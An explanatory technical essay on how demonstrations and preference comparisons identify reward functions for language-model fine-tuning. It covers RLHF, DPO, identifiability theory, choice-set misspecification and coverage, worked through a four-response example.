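# What demonstrations and preference comparisons each reveal about a reward for language models

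## Demonstrations, comparisons and the reward models learned from them

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and so assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large collection of documents. The model can then continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions well, so they train it further. Much of this further training depends on a reward model, a learned function that scores a response to a prompt. Nobody knows how to write such a function by hand, so developers estimate it from what people do.

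Most of the evidence about the reward comes from demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is a response that a person, or a stronger model, writes as an example of what to do. A comparison is a judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a polite reply with an apology and a new deadline. The comparison adds a second reply, in which the student says roughly that they were busy and professors have to deal with it, and a label marking the polite reply as better.

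Demonstrations can contain good behaviour that the model would almost never produce by itself. When annotators compare responses, they can rank ones that none of them could have written. Whether a developer needs both kinds of data depends on what each can reveal about the reward, which depends on how the developer uses the data in training.

### The usual order of training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known description of the standard three-step pipeline. The system it describes, InstructGPT, started from OpenAI's GPT-3, and about 40 contractors wrote its demonstrations and judged its outputs.

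The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a language model, called the policy, to make the demonstrations more likely. SFT maximises the average of log π(y|x) over the demonstrations, where π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives to response y on prompt x. This amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrator's distribution and the policy's. KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are by averaging, over responses drawn from the demonstrator, the logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrator's probability to the policy's. It is zero when the distributions agree. SFT moves the policy towards whatever the demonstrator tends to write, without using a reward. For InstructGPT, the SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts.

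In the second step, the developer samples several responses from the fine-tuned policy, asks people which they prefer, and fits a reward model to their answers. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses for each of 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The labels were noisy, with two labellers agreeing about 73% of the time. Most of the responses came from the supervised policies, which is still the preferred practice. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book, that models differ in the patterns of their text, so comparing a model's own outputs (on-policy samples) makes training more robust. Demonstrations need not come from the model, so people can write them. Lambert also points out that the preferred response may be wrong, because people only judge it better than the alternative, which may also be wrong.

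The third step is reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores. The quantity it maximises is

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is a reference policy, normally the one that SFT produced, and β sets the strength of the penalty for leaving it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

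The problem has an exact solution, which is useful to have in view:

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β)

Training multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, so a response that starts at zero stays at zero. A response that starts at one in a million needs a reward about 14β higher than that of a common response to become as likely, since the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8.

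Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward, which let them express the difference in reward between two responses in terms of how much the policy has raised each one's log-probability relative to the reference model. They substituted that expression into the reward model's loss and trained the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

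Current recipes are longer than the plain three-step version, which Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, date to 2022 and 2023. Open recipes of 2024 ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer and no reward model is needed. Large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems became central in 2025, and by 2026 recipes had split training across many specialist models. Human data is still useful where no program can check the result. Zeng and colleagues cite the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers added SFT and preference training because a version trained only on rule-based rewards mixed languages in its answers.

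In the classic pipeline, demonstrations train the policy and comparisons train the reward model, with little interaction between the two. InstructGPT's reward model started from the SFT model's weights, and its developers shifted its scores so that the demonstrations averaged zero, but no demonstration entered its loss. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* that this separation wastes information, because a written response also reveals something about what people prefer. Using that information requires a model of how a reward gives rise to a demonstration, alongside the usual model of how it gives rise to a comparison.

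### Two likelihoods

A likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to the data. Fitting a reward by maximum likelihood means searching for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable.

For comparisons nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. It takes the chance that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ to be

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x,y₁) / [exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)]

which is the logistic function of the difference r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂). Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of one gives 73% and a gap of three gives 95%. Only the gap counts, so adding the same amount to every response's reward on a prompt changes nothing, a simple case of the reward ambiguity that the data cannot remove. One way to arrive at the formula, which Zeng and colleagues take from the economics of discrete choice, is to suppose that the judge perceives each reward with a random error and picks whichever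 looks larger. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly.

For demonstrations the corresponding model is a choice among all possible responses:

P(demonstrator writes y) = exp(λ r(x,y)) / Σ exp(λ r(x,y′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every response y′ that the demonstrator could have written. The number λ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks better responses over worse ones. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the probability concentrates on the best response. Such a demonstrator is called Boltzmann-rational. Inferring a reward from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. It differs from SFT in that the probabilities must come from some reward, whereas SFT raises the probability of the demonstrations by any means the policy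 allows.

The denominator has too many terms to compute directly. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Training instead approximates the sum with responses sampled from the current policy. Each update raises the score of the demonstration and lowers the scores of the sampled responses. In the version that Zeng and colleagues describe, the difference between the two scores can pass through the same logistic loss as in the Bradley–Terry case. This turns each demonstration into a comparison with a response from the model, in which the demonstration is assumed to be better.

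### One choice model with different options

The formulas resemble each other because both describe a choice from a set of options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that many kinds of human feedback are such choices, made approximately in line with the reward. In their work on robots, the options are trajectories; for a language model, they are responses. Their general formula is the Boltzmann one above, with the sum running over whatever options the person had. When the set contains two responses and λ = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model; when the set contains everything the demonstrator could have written, it is the likelihood of a demonstration. Switching a robot off also counts as a choice, since the person could have left it running.

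Jeon and colleagues justify this model of choice by starting from a person who settles for good enough, and whose choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average. Many distributions of choices fit that description. The Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy of these, so using it adds no further assumptions. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller λ.

Others reach the same unification differently. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) starts with a model of how people rank K options. When K = 2, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. When the options are all possible trajectories and the learner sees only what the person did, it becomes maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the established method for demonstrations. Li and colleagues instead start from the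 demonstrator's distribution over all responses, keep only two responses, and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. This step assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that removing other options leaves the odds between the remaining two unchanged.

The set of options determines what a choice can reveal. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must cross a room to a goal, with a rug in the way. If a person compares a path over the rug with a path around it and picks the second, the choice is evidence about the rug but not about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug is evidence about both, since the person could have shown a path that ended somewhere else. If the person is perfectly rational, a comparison shows only that the winner's reward is at least the loser's, while a demonstration shows that the chosen path's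 reward is at least that of every alternative.

On this account a demonstration looks much more informative than a comparison, but this depends on an assumption about which options the demonstrator chose from. Nobody observes those options, unlike in a comparison, where they are on the screen. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner who assumes the wrong set may infer a worse reward. For language, the obvious candidate is the set of all possible strings of text, which is surely too large because people cannot write everything they would recognise as good.

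If the model holds, demonstrations and comparisons are easy to combine. Both likelihoods depend on the same reward, so if the observations are independent given that reward, we can multiply the likelihoods or add their logarithms. Li and colleagues do this with a weight on the demonstrations. Setting that weight to zero gives the reward-model and reinforcement-learning steps of the standard pipeline, which learns its reward model without demonstrations.

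### A prompt with four responses

A small example shows how demonstrations and comparisons differ. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, whose true rewards no one observes directly. The policy is the model before it has trained on any demonstration for this prompt.

| Response | True reward | Policy samples it | People write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | never |
| B | 1 | about 38% | 25% |
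| C | 2 | one time in a million | 75% |
| D | 3 | 2% | never, though they recognise it as best |

Comparisons between the policy's own samples can easily show that D has a higher reward than A. D appears in about 4% of pairs of independent samples, and a Bradley–Terry judge prefers it to A 95% of the time. C appears in only about two pairs in a million, so comparisons rarely test it. Reinforcement learning does not make up for C's rarity. Even with the true reward, at β = 1, the formula for the KL-penalised policy raises D's probability from 2% to about 20% but leaves C's below four in a million.

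Demonstrations have the opposite gap. People write C three times as often as B, which is what a Boltzmann-rational writer with λ of about 1.1 would do if B and C were the only options. With all four responses available, the same writer would produce D about two-thirds of the time. A reward fitted on the assumption that all four were available must therefore give D a low score to account for its absence. It also ranks A low for the same reason, though for A this is correct. SFT has a similar problem. A policy that copied these demonstrations perfectly would write C 75% of the time and never write D, so comparisons between its samples could not reintroduce D.

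A policy that settles on D does not need C on this prompt. The example includes both to save space. On a real prompt, the best response within reach may be like C, which people write readily but the policy almost never samples, or like D, which the policy sometimes samples but no person can write. The developer will not know in advance which kind it is. The remaining question is who or what can find each kind.

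## What each source would reveal with unlimited data

More data would remove the part of a developer's uncertainty about the reward that comes from having too few examples. Some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data, because two different reward functions can lead people to write and judge in exactly the same way. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it.

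Under ideal conditions, demonstrations and comparisons reveal almost the same thing about the reward. They look so different in the four-response example because it doesn't meet those conditions.

### One prompt and a fixed list of responses

Take a single prompt with a finite list of possible responses. Suppose that a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model compares every pair many times, so that the developer knows how often each response wins. Taking the logarithm of the odds undoes the logistic function:

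log [P(y₁ beats y₂) / P(y₂ beats y₁)] = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)

This gives the developer every difference in reward on the prompt. Zeng and colleagues state that once the reward of a reference response is known, only one reward function fits the comparisons best. Without that reward, the comparisons leave only a constant added to every reward on the prompt undetermined. The constant does not affect training, because it multiplies every term π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

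Now suppose that a Boltzmann-rational writer answers the same prompt many times and could produce any response on the list. People also have habits, such as using short and familiar phrases, that have little to do with quality. Let q(y|x) be the probability that the writer would produce y if reward played no part. This is the writer's prior, and the probability of a demonstration becomes proportional to q(y|x) × exp(λ r(x,y)). For any two responses,

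log [P(writes y₁) / P(writes y₂)] − log [q(y₁|x) / q(y₂|x)] = λ [r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]

A developer who knows q can therefore recover every difference in reward, multiplied by λ. The additive constant is still undetermined, as before, and so is the scale, because a careful writer facing small differences in reward behaves like a careless writer facing large ones.

In the example, the true rewards of A, B, C and D are 0, 1, 2 and 3. A writer with λ of about 1.1, no habits and all four responses available would write them 2.5%, 7.5%, 22.5% and 67.5% of the time. Each is three times as frequent as the one before, so the developer learns that the rewards are equally spaced but not how large the steps are. Comparing one pair often enough settles that. If the judge picks D over C 73% of the time, the step is one. (The judge's reliability is unknown too, but the Bradley–Terry model avoids the problem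 by measuring reward in units of the judge's noise.)

Not knowing the reward's scale matters little if the scale is the same for every prompt, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the trained policy as halving β, which the developer has to choose anyway. The unknown scale matters more if writers are more careful on some prompts than on others, because no single β then corrects for all of them. Otherwise, both sources give the same ranking and the same relative gaps, so a developer with unlimited data from one would gain almost nothing from the other.

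The prior q matters more than the scale. If q is unknown, demonstrations reveal nothing about the reward, because any reward function can reproduce the observed frequencies exactly when paired with some q. For example, a response may be common because people think it is good or because it is the first thing that comes to mind.

A demonstrator who always writes the best response, D, shows the developer that none of A, B and C is better, but not how those three rank. Flawless demonstrations therefore carry less information about the reward than slightly flawed ones, though ranking demonstrations of different quality would recover some of what is missing. A judge who never makes a mistake reveals the full ranking, but not how much better one response is than another.

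| Source, with every response available | What it identifies | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry comparisons | every difference in reward | a constant |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations, known prior | every difference, times λ | a constant and the scale |
| Comparisons without errors | the ranking | the size of every gap |
| Demonstrations of the best response only | which response is best | everything below it |

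The last row is enough for a developer who only wants the best response, but training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. In the example, such training raised the probability of D to only about 20%. If D's reward were 30 instead of 3, the ranking would be the same, but the trained policy would write D almost every time.

### Sorting reward functions by the data they produce

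*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) provides the general theory. They study tasks with many steps, modelled as Markov decision processes. At each step, an agent in some state takes an action and moves to a new state with a certain probability. The reward function scores each transition, and a discount factor γ, below one, makes later rewards count for less. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards.

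Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that maps each reward function to the data the source would produce in the limit, such as the exact probability of every comparison. They group together reward functions for which f gives the same data, and call this grouping the invariance partition of f. No amount of data from the source can distinguish between reward functions in the same group, so even unlimited data can only narrow the true reward down to its group.

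Partitions can be used to order sources by ambiguity. Source f is no more ambiguous than source g if any two reward functions that produce the same data under f also produce the same data under g. A developer can use the same test to check whether an ambiguity is harmless, by replacing g with the trained policy. If reward functions that produce the same data under f always lead to the same policy, it does not matter which of them the developer ends up with.

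Skalse and colleagues describe the groups by listing the changes to a reward function that leave the data the same. Two of these changes matter most here. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. After discounting, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so the return of a whole trajectory changes only by −Φ of the starting state. Redistribution over next states raises the reward for some outcomes of an action and lowers it for others, while keeping the action's average reward the same.

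Their Theorem 3.2 covers demonstrators who take only optimal actions and take each of them at least some of the time. Their behaviour leaves open every change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal in every state, which is the many-step version of the last row of the table. Theorem 3.3 covers Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, whose behaviour leaves open only potential shaping and redistribution. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) similarly shows that expert behaviour alone identifies the reward only up to a potential, and stresses that this limit comes from the model of behaviour, so no choice of estimator can remove it.

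Theorems 3.8 to 3.10 are about comparisons. If a judge with Boltzmann noise compares fragments of trajectories of any length, the data identify the reward of every possible transition. This works because the judge can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero by definition. If the judge compares only complete trajectories, the data can't distinguish between rewards that differ by potential shaping where Φ is the same in every starting state.

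How much error-free comparisons of fragments reveal about the reward depends on the task. They never determine its scale. In the least informative tasks, the rewards could also be transformed in any way that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero. Suppose one action has reward 1 and another has reward 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice then ties with taking the second once, which fixes the ratio between their rewards. If only one transition has a nonzero reward, and that reward is positive, any other positive value would produce the same comparisons.

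For a language model answering a single prompt, the prompt is the starting state and the whole response is one action that ends the episode. Nothing random follows, so there is nothing to redistribute, and potential shaping only adds a constant for each prompt. Theorem 3.3 takes the scale as known but otherwise gives the same result as the derivation above. In Theorem 3.9, the same constant applies to all starting states because the judge can compare trajectories that start differently. Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt keeps its own constant, as with demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues observe in an appendix that Boltzmann-rational policies and Boltzmann comparisons of trajectories have the same invariances if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

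In longer conversations, demonstrations and comparisons can reveal different amounts about the reward, because users respond unpredictably. Suppose an assistant can ask a clarifying question, which half of users answer. One reward function gives 0 whether or not the user answers. Another gives +1 if the user answers and −1 if not. Asking is worth 0 on average under both, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator asks equally often and the demonstrations are identical. Comparisons between complete conversations distinguish the two reward functions, since under the second the judge tends to prefer conversations in which the user answered. Comparisons are strictly less ambiguous here, and demonstrations add no information beyond them.

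The extra ambiguity is harmless as long as the share of users who answer stays at half. If the share rises to nine in ten, asking is worth 0.8 under the second reward function and still 0 under the first. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when transition probabilities change after learning, a source that does not rule out redistribution puts no limit on the average reward that the learned function assigns to the affected actions.

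### Why a judge who makes mistakes reveals more

Noisy comparisons reveal more about a reward than perfect ones because the rate of mistakes depends on the gap in reward between the two responses. Win rates of 73% and 95% indicate gaps of one and three, whereas a perfect judge would pick the better response every time in both cases. The size of the gaps matters when outcomes are random, because a ranking of three outcomes doesn't determine whether the middle one is better than an even gamble between the other two.

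Comparisons reveal the size of a reward gap only if the judge's error rate depends on that gap. A judge who presses the wrong button on one comparison in ten, whatever the gap, reveals only the ranking. Disagreement between annotators causes a similar problem. If 70% firmly prefer one response and 30% firmly prefer the other, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of about 0.85, even though no one was unsure. The theory also assumes that the judge sees each pair many times. A developer with one label per pair has to estimate how often each response would win by pooling pairs that the reward model treats as similar.

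Richer models of the judge can make identification harder. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each response's reward with its own average and spread. Comparisons alone cannot identify the averages and spreads, because multiplying them all by the same factor leaves every preference unchanged. The paper proves that labels would identify both if they gave, for each single response, the probability that its reward exceeds each of two fixed thresholds.

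The criterion judges use to compare long trajectories also matters. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites work by Knox and colleagues in which the reward is easier to identify if people compare trajectories by regret, meaning how far each falls short of the best decisions, than by total reward. The two criteria are equivalent for complete responses to a single prompt.

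### A test for complementary sources

Sources can't always be ranked by ambiguity. Source f may separate two reward functions that source g cannot, while g separates another two that f cannot. Neither is then less ambiguous than the other, and Skalse and colleagues call them incomparable. Their Theorem 4.1 states that combining incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than either leaves alone. This is because the combined data detects every change to the reward that either source detects, and each source detects some change that the other misses.

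Demonstrations and comparisons are complementary if there is one pair of reward functions that only demonstrations can distinguish and another pair that only comparisons can. If either pair does not exist, one source is redundant.

Skalse and colleagues give an example of two data sources that together narrow down the reward more than either does alone: the expected return of each action in each state, and the total return of each episode. Redistribution leaves the first unchanged, and some potential shaping leaves the second unchanged. But they add that most data sources appear to have similar kinds of ambiguity when the environment is fixed, and suggest gathering data from several environments instead. On this theory, there is little reason to collect both demonstrations and comparisons for single prompts, unless one of them is cheaper.

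The theory, however, supposes unlimited data, access to every response that matters and people who behave exactly as the learner's model says. For demonstrations and comparisons of language model outputs, the redundancy depends on three assumptions:

- **Full coverage.** Every response that matters turns up in the comparisons, and the demonstrator could have written it.
- **A correct model of the demonstrator.** The learner knows the prior, and the writer's choices follow the Boltzmann formula.
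- **Equal skill at writing and judging.** People can write any response that they would recognise as good.

Coverage is the easiest condition to check against the example. Comparing A with B and B with D fixes the rewards of A, B and D relative to one another, so the comparisons do not have to include every pair. They do have to include C somewhere, and C appears in about two pairs in a million. With unlimited data, that is frequent enough to determine C's reward, but with any realistic amount of data the reward remains undetermined.

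The second assumption is never exactly true. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how much error the inference can tolerate. If the learned reward must rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model can have the wrong value of λ but no other error. If the reward only needs to have the right optimal policies, the model works for any demonstrator who takes every action with some probability and takes the best actions most often. If the learner instead assumes a perfect demonstrator, any error in that assumption can make the reward fail both standards.

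Skalse and Abate also prove that under any continuous model of behaviour, an arbitrarily small change in the demonstrator's policy can make the inferred reward as wrong as their measure allows. The proof relies on rewards close to zero, which makes the result less worrying. If two responses have rewards of 0.01 and 0, a writer with λ = 1 and no habits produces the better one 50.25% of the time, so a shift of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate think rewards are unlikely to be this flat.

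The people in the example do not meet even the weaker of the two standards, because they write C most often and the best response is D.

### Reading "never written" as "unwanted"

D breaks the assumption of equal skill. A learner that assumes all four responses were available treats D's absence from the demonstrations as evidence against D.

If D never appears, more demonstrations increase the error in its fitted reward. Suppose the learner gives D a probability of 1/N after N demonstrations. With λ = 1.1, the fitted reward places D about 8 below C after 10,000 demonstrations and about 12 below after a million, although D's true reward is 1 above C's. The fitted reward also ties D with A, the worst response.

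The demonstration model assumes that people have complete information about the available options, which Zeng and colleagues name as a limitation. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study what happens when this assumption fails. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet infers that they like bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

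Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing paths across four grids containing lava and a goal. Each simulated person picked the best path from a limited set, and a robot inferred the reward while assuming a different set. They measured how much true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right set. They ran 24 trials of each kind of error.

D matches the case in which the robot's set contained everything the person could do plus something better that the person could not do. The average loss was 0.23 and the median was zero. When the robot's set also left out some of the person's real options, the average loss rose to 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. In those trials, the person's chosen path could be the worst one in the robot's set, which led the robot to infer the opposite of the true reward.

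Something close to the worst case happens when a training method treats each demonstration as better than a sample from the model. If the demonstration is C and the sample is D, the learner acts as if the person had chosen between C and D. The person's real options were B and C, so the assumed set leaves out B and includes D, which is better than C. The policy samples D 2% of the time, and every pair that contains D is labeled wrongly.

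The error disappears if the learner limits the options to what people can write. With only B and C in the denominator, the demonstrations show that C is better than B but do not determine the rewards of A and D. Freedman and colleagues seem to advise the opposite, assuming a large set when in doubt, because a large set is less likely to leave out something the person could have done and did little harm on average when the best option was within the person's reach. For text, the largest set is every possible string, and using it does harm when the best response is beyond the writer's ability. A narrower set is better only if the developer has a fair idea of what annotators can produce.

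### Combining the sources and choosing among what remains

With the options corrected, the example passes the test for complementary sources. Comparisons between the policy's samples identify only the relative rewards of A, B and D, and demonstrations identify only the difference in reward between B and C. Because B appears in both, the developer can put all four responses on one scale. If the two sources had no response in common, the developer couldn't tell how C compares with A or D.

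The demonstrations show that C is certainly better than B, but they give the gap in reward only as 1.1/λ. Here λ is the writer's rationality parameter, which is unknown (Jeon and colleagues allow each kind of feedback its own). If λ is 1.1, C is 1 above B and worse than D, but if λ is 0.5, C is 2.2 above B and slightly better than D.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose a way to act on this kind of partial knowledge. They represent each piece of feedback by the set of reward functions compatible with it, so combining feedback means intersecting the sets. They then define a loss for the intended use and choose the option whose worst loss, over all reward functions in the intersection, is smallest. Most existing methods instead pick any reward function in the intersection and treat it as true.

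In a small simulated example, the task was to estimate how strongly a person preferred one policy to another, and the true value was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, were consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02. An estimate at the midpoint, 0.2, could be wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary reward function compatible with the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

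The same reasoning helps with C and D. Suppose the developer knows only that λ is between 0.5 and 2. If A's reward is set to zero, D's reward is 3 and C's is between about 1.5 and 3.2. Choosing D loses at most 0.2, while choosing C could lose 1.5. D is therefore the safer choice, even though some reward functions that fit all the data rank C first.

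## What comparisons between a model's own outputs leave unknown

Comparisons between the policy's own samples can test a rare response only once it has turned up, which may take a long time. If the policy writes a response with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the four-response example, the policy writes D 2% of the time, so D has about a 28% chance of appearing in 16 samples and is almost certain to appear in 300. The policy writes C one time in a million, so C has about a 2% chance of appearing in 20,000 samples. The developer would need about 690,000 samples for an even chance of seeing C.

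If the policy samples responses A, B and D but never C, annotators can't compare C with the others. The reward model will still score C, because it scores any text, but the score depends entirely on how the model generalises from comparisons among A, B and D. If the score is wrong, those comparisons won't reveal it.

### Coverage coefficients

Coverage is how much probability the source of the data gives to the responses that matter for the final policy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, measure it with a coefficient. Take a target policy π̃ that the developer would like to end up with, and a policy π that generates the data. The coefficient is

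the average of π̃(y|x) / π(y|x), over responses y drawn from π̃

The coefficient equals one when the two policies agree, and it grows as the target puts more probability on responses that π rarely writes. For a target that always writes the same response, it is one divided by the probability of that response under π. In the example, the coefficient is 50 for a target that always writes D and a million for one that always writes C.

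Huang and colleagues cite a theorem that limits how far a learned policy can fall short of the target, for one method of learning from a fixed set of comparisons. The limit is proportional to the coefficient divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. C's coefficient is 20,000 times D's, so C needs 400 million times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. This is a worst-case bound, and a particular problem may need far fewer.

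In this literature's convergence theorems, "the optimal policy" usually means the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. In the example, with β = 1, that policy writes A 29% of the time, B 51% and D 20%, and still almost never writes C. Its coverage coefficient is only 2.8, so the starting policy covers it very well, but this is because the KL penalty has already excluded C from the optimum. A theorem can therefore guarantee fast convergence to this policy without implying anything about whether C is good.

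### Whether pretraining already provides coverage

One reply is that responses like C are unusual. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text before any annotator sees its output, so the model may already give most good responses enough probability.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) give theoretical support for this reply in *The Coverage Principle*. They study best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses and a scorer picks the best. Their measure, the coverage profile at N, is the chance that a response drawn from a target distribution is at least N times as likely under the target as under the model. They prove that on tasks where each response either succeeds or fails, best-of-N falls short of the target by roughly this amount. Suppose the target in the example is what people write. B adds nothing to the profile, because the policy writes it more often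 than people do. People write C 750,000 times as often as the policy does, so the profile is 75% for every N up to 750,000.

Chen and colleagues' main result is that next-token prediction improves coverage faster than its loss suggests. The KL divergence between the training data and the model tends to grow with response length, so a guarantee based on KL alone would require N to grow exponentially with length. They show that the coverage profile does not depend on length in this way. In their experiments on a graph reasoning task, the final KL divergence rose in proportion to sequence length, while the coverage profile stayed about the same.

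The result assumes that good responses to the task are reasonably likely in the training data. Pretraining therefore makes C common only if people have already written things like C in answer to prompts like this one. In the same experiments, further training sometimes made coverage worse even as KL divergence continued to improve.

Good coverage at the start can also disappear during reinforcement learning. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case in which the model initially writes a suboptimal response twice as often as the best one and divides the remaining probability among responses with zero reward. The policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE changes each response's score in proportion to how often the model writes it, so the suboptimal response gains faster. Before training comes within ε of the best possible reward, the probability of the best response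 falls to the order of e^(−1/(4√ε)). For ε = 0.0001, that is about one in 70 billion.

Average reward rises throughout this phase, so a developer who watched only the reward would notice nothing wrong. The proof uses exact averages over all responses. With a realistic number of samples, the best response would stop appearing in the data. The case is constructed, but the mechanism requires only a mediocre response that starts out more common than the best one.

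### What a KL penalty protects against

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains why reinforcement learning can work even if the reward model's scores for rare responses are unreliable, and why DPO is at greater risk of failing. It distinguishes two coverage conditions, both about the largest ratio between the probability that some policy gives a response and the probability that the reference policy gives it.

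Global coverage requires this ratio to stay below a constant for every possible policy. In the example, the constant must be at least a million, because one possible policy always writes C. For real text, the constant would be too large to be useful, because there are so many possible responses that the reference policy must give some of them a tiny probability. Local coverage requires the ratio to stay below a constant only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

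Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail without global coverage. Their proof uses three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the reference policy never produces y₃. In DPO, a response's implied reward is β times the rise in its log-probability from the reference policy. Suppose β = 0.1 and the implied rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both 0.01 too low. Each then has e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of the probability it should have. The probabilities must sum to one, so the other 10% goes to y₃. This makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite and the objective minus infinity.

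Both responses contain the same error in this proof, so it doesn't affect any comparison between them. Adding a constant to the reward of every listed response is harmless when the list is complete, but here the list is incomplete, so the constant determines how much probability goes to responses that no annotator has seen.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, reach the same conclusion for unlimited data. Minimising the DPO loss fixes the ratios between the probabilities of responses that appear in the comparisons, but the loss does not depend on the probability of any other response. If annotators only compare A, B and D, a policy that never writes C has the same loss as one that writes C 90% of the time, as long as A, B and D are in the right proportions.

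These arguments show that bad policies fit the data, but training may not produce them, because it starts from the reference policy and normally changes it gradually. A real language model also gives every string some probability, so the KL divergence would be large rather than infinite.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty avoids the problem because it samples from the current policy. If y₃ gains probability, it starts to appear in the samples, and the penalty lowers its probability again. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, the KL divergence of the trained policy is at most 2R′/β. The shortfall in performance is then at most proportional to the local coverage constant times the square root of the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's samples.

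The bound on the scores is essential. Suppose the reward model gives C a score of 20, when its true reward is 2. This adds only about 0.0003 to the mean squared error because C is so rare. But with β = 1, the trained policy would write C more than 99% of the time. If the developer clips all scores at 3, the policy writes C at most about ten times in a million, and the mistake does almost no harm.

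The KL penalty protects the policy from overrated rare responses by keeping it away from rare responses in general, including good ones. Song and colleagues acknowledge that local coverage can also be a demanding condition. With R′ = 3 and β = 1, the KL divergence can be as large as 6, and a policy within that distance could write C 48% of the time, about 480,000 times its original probability.

Their experiments support this explanation of why DPO is vulnerable. They added a KL penalty to DPO and computed it on fresh samples from the policy, which required no new labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence from the reference policy fell from 69 to 49, and the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the comparison summaries rose from 44% to 50.5%. The method still did worse than full reinforcement learning, so the lack of this penalty probably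 explains only part of the gap between DPO and reinforcement learning.

### Looking for rare responses

A developer who collects comparisons in rounds can change what the policy samples between rounds. The simplest method is to label a batch of the policy's samples, update the policy and sample again. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) show that this improves coverage without deliberate exploration, because each update brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch contains more informative pairs. Under their assumptions, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε grows with ln(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² for a learner restricted to the initial policy's samples. For ε = 0.01, those factors are 4.6 and 10,000.

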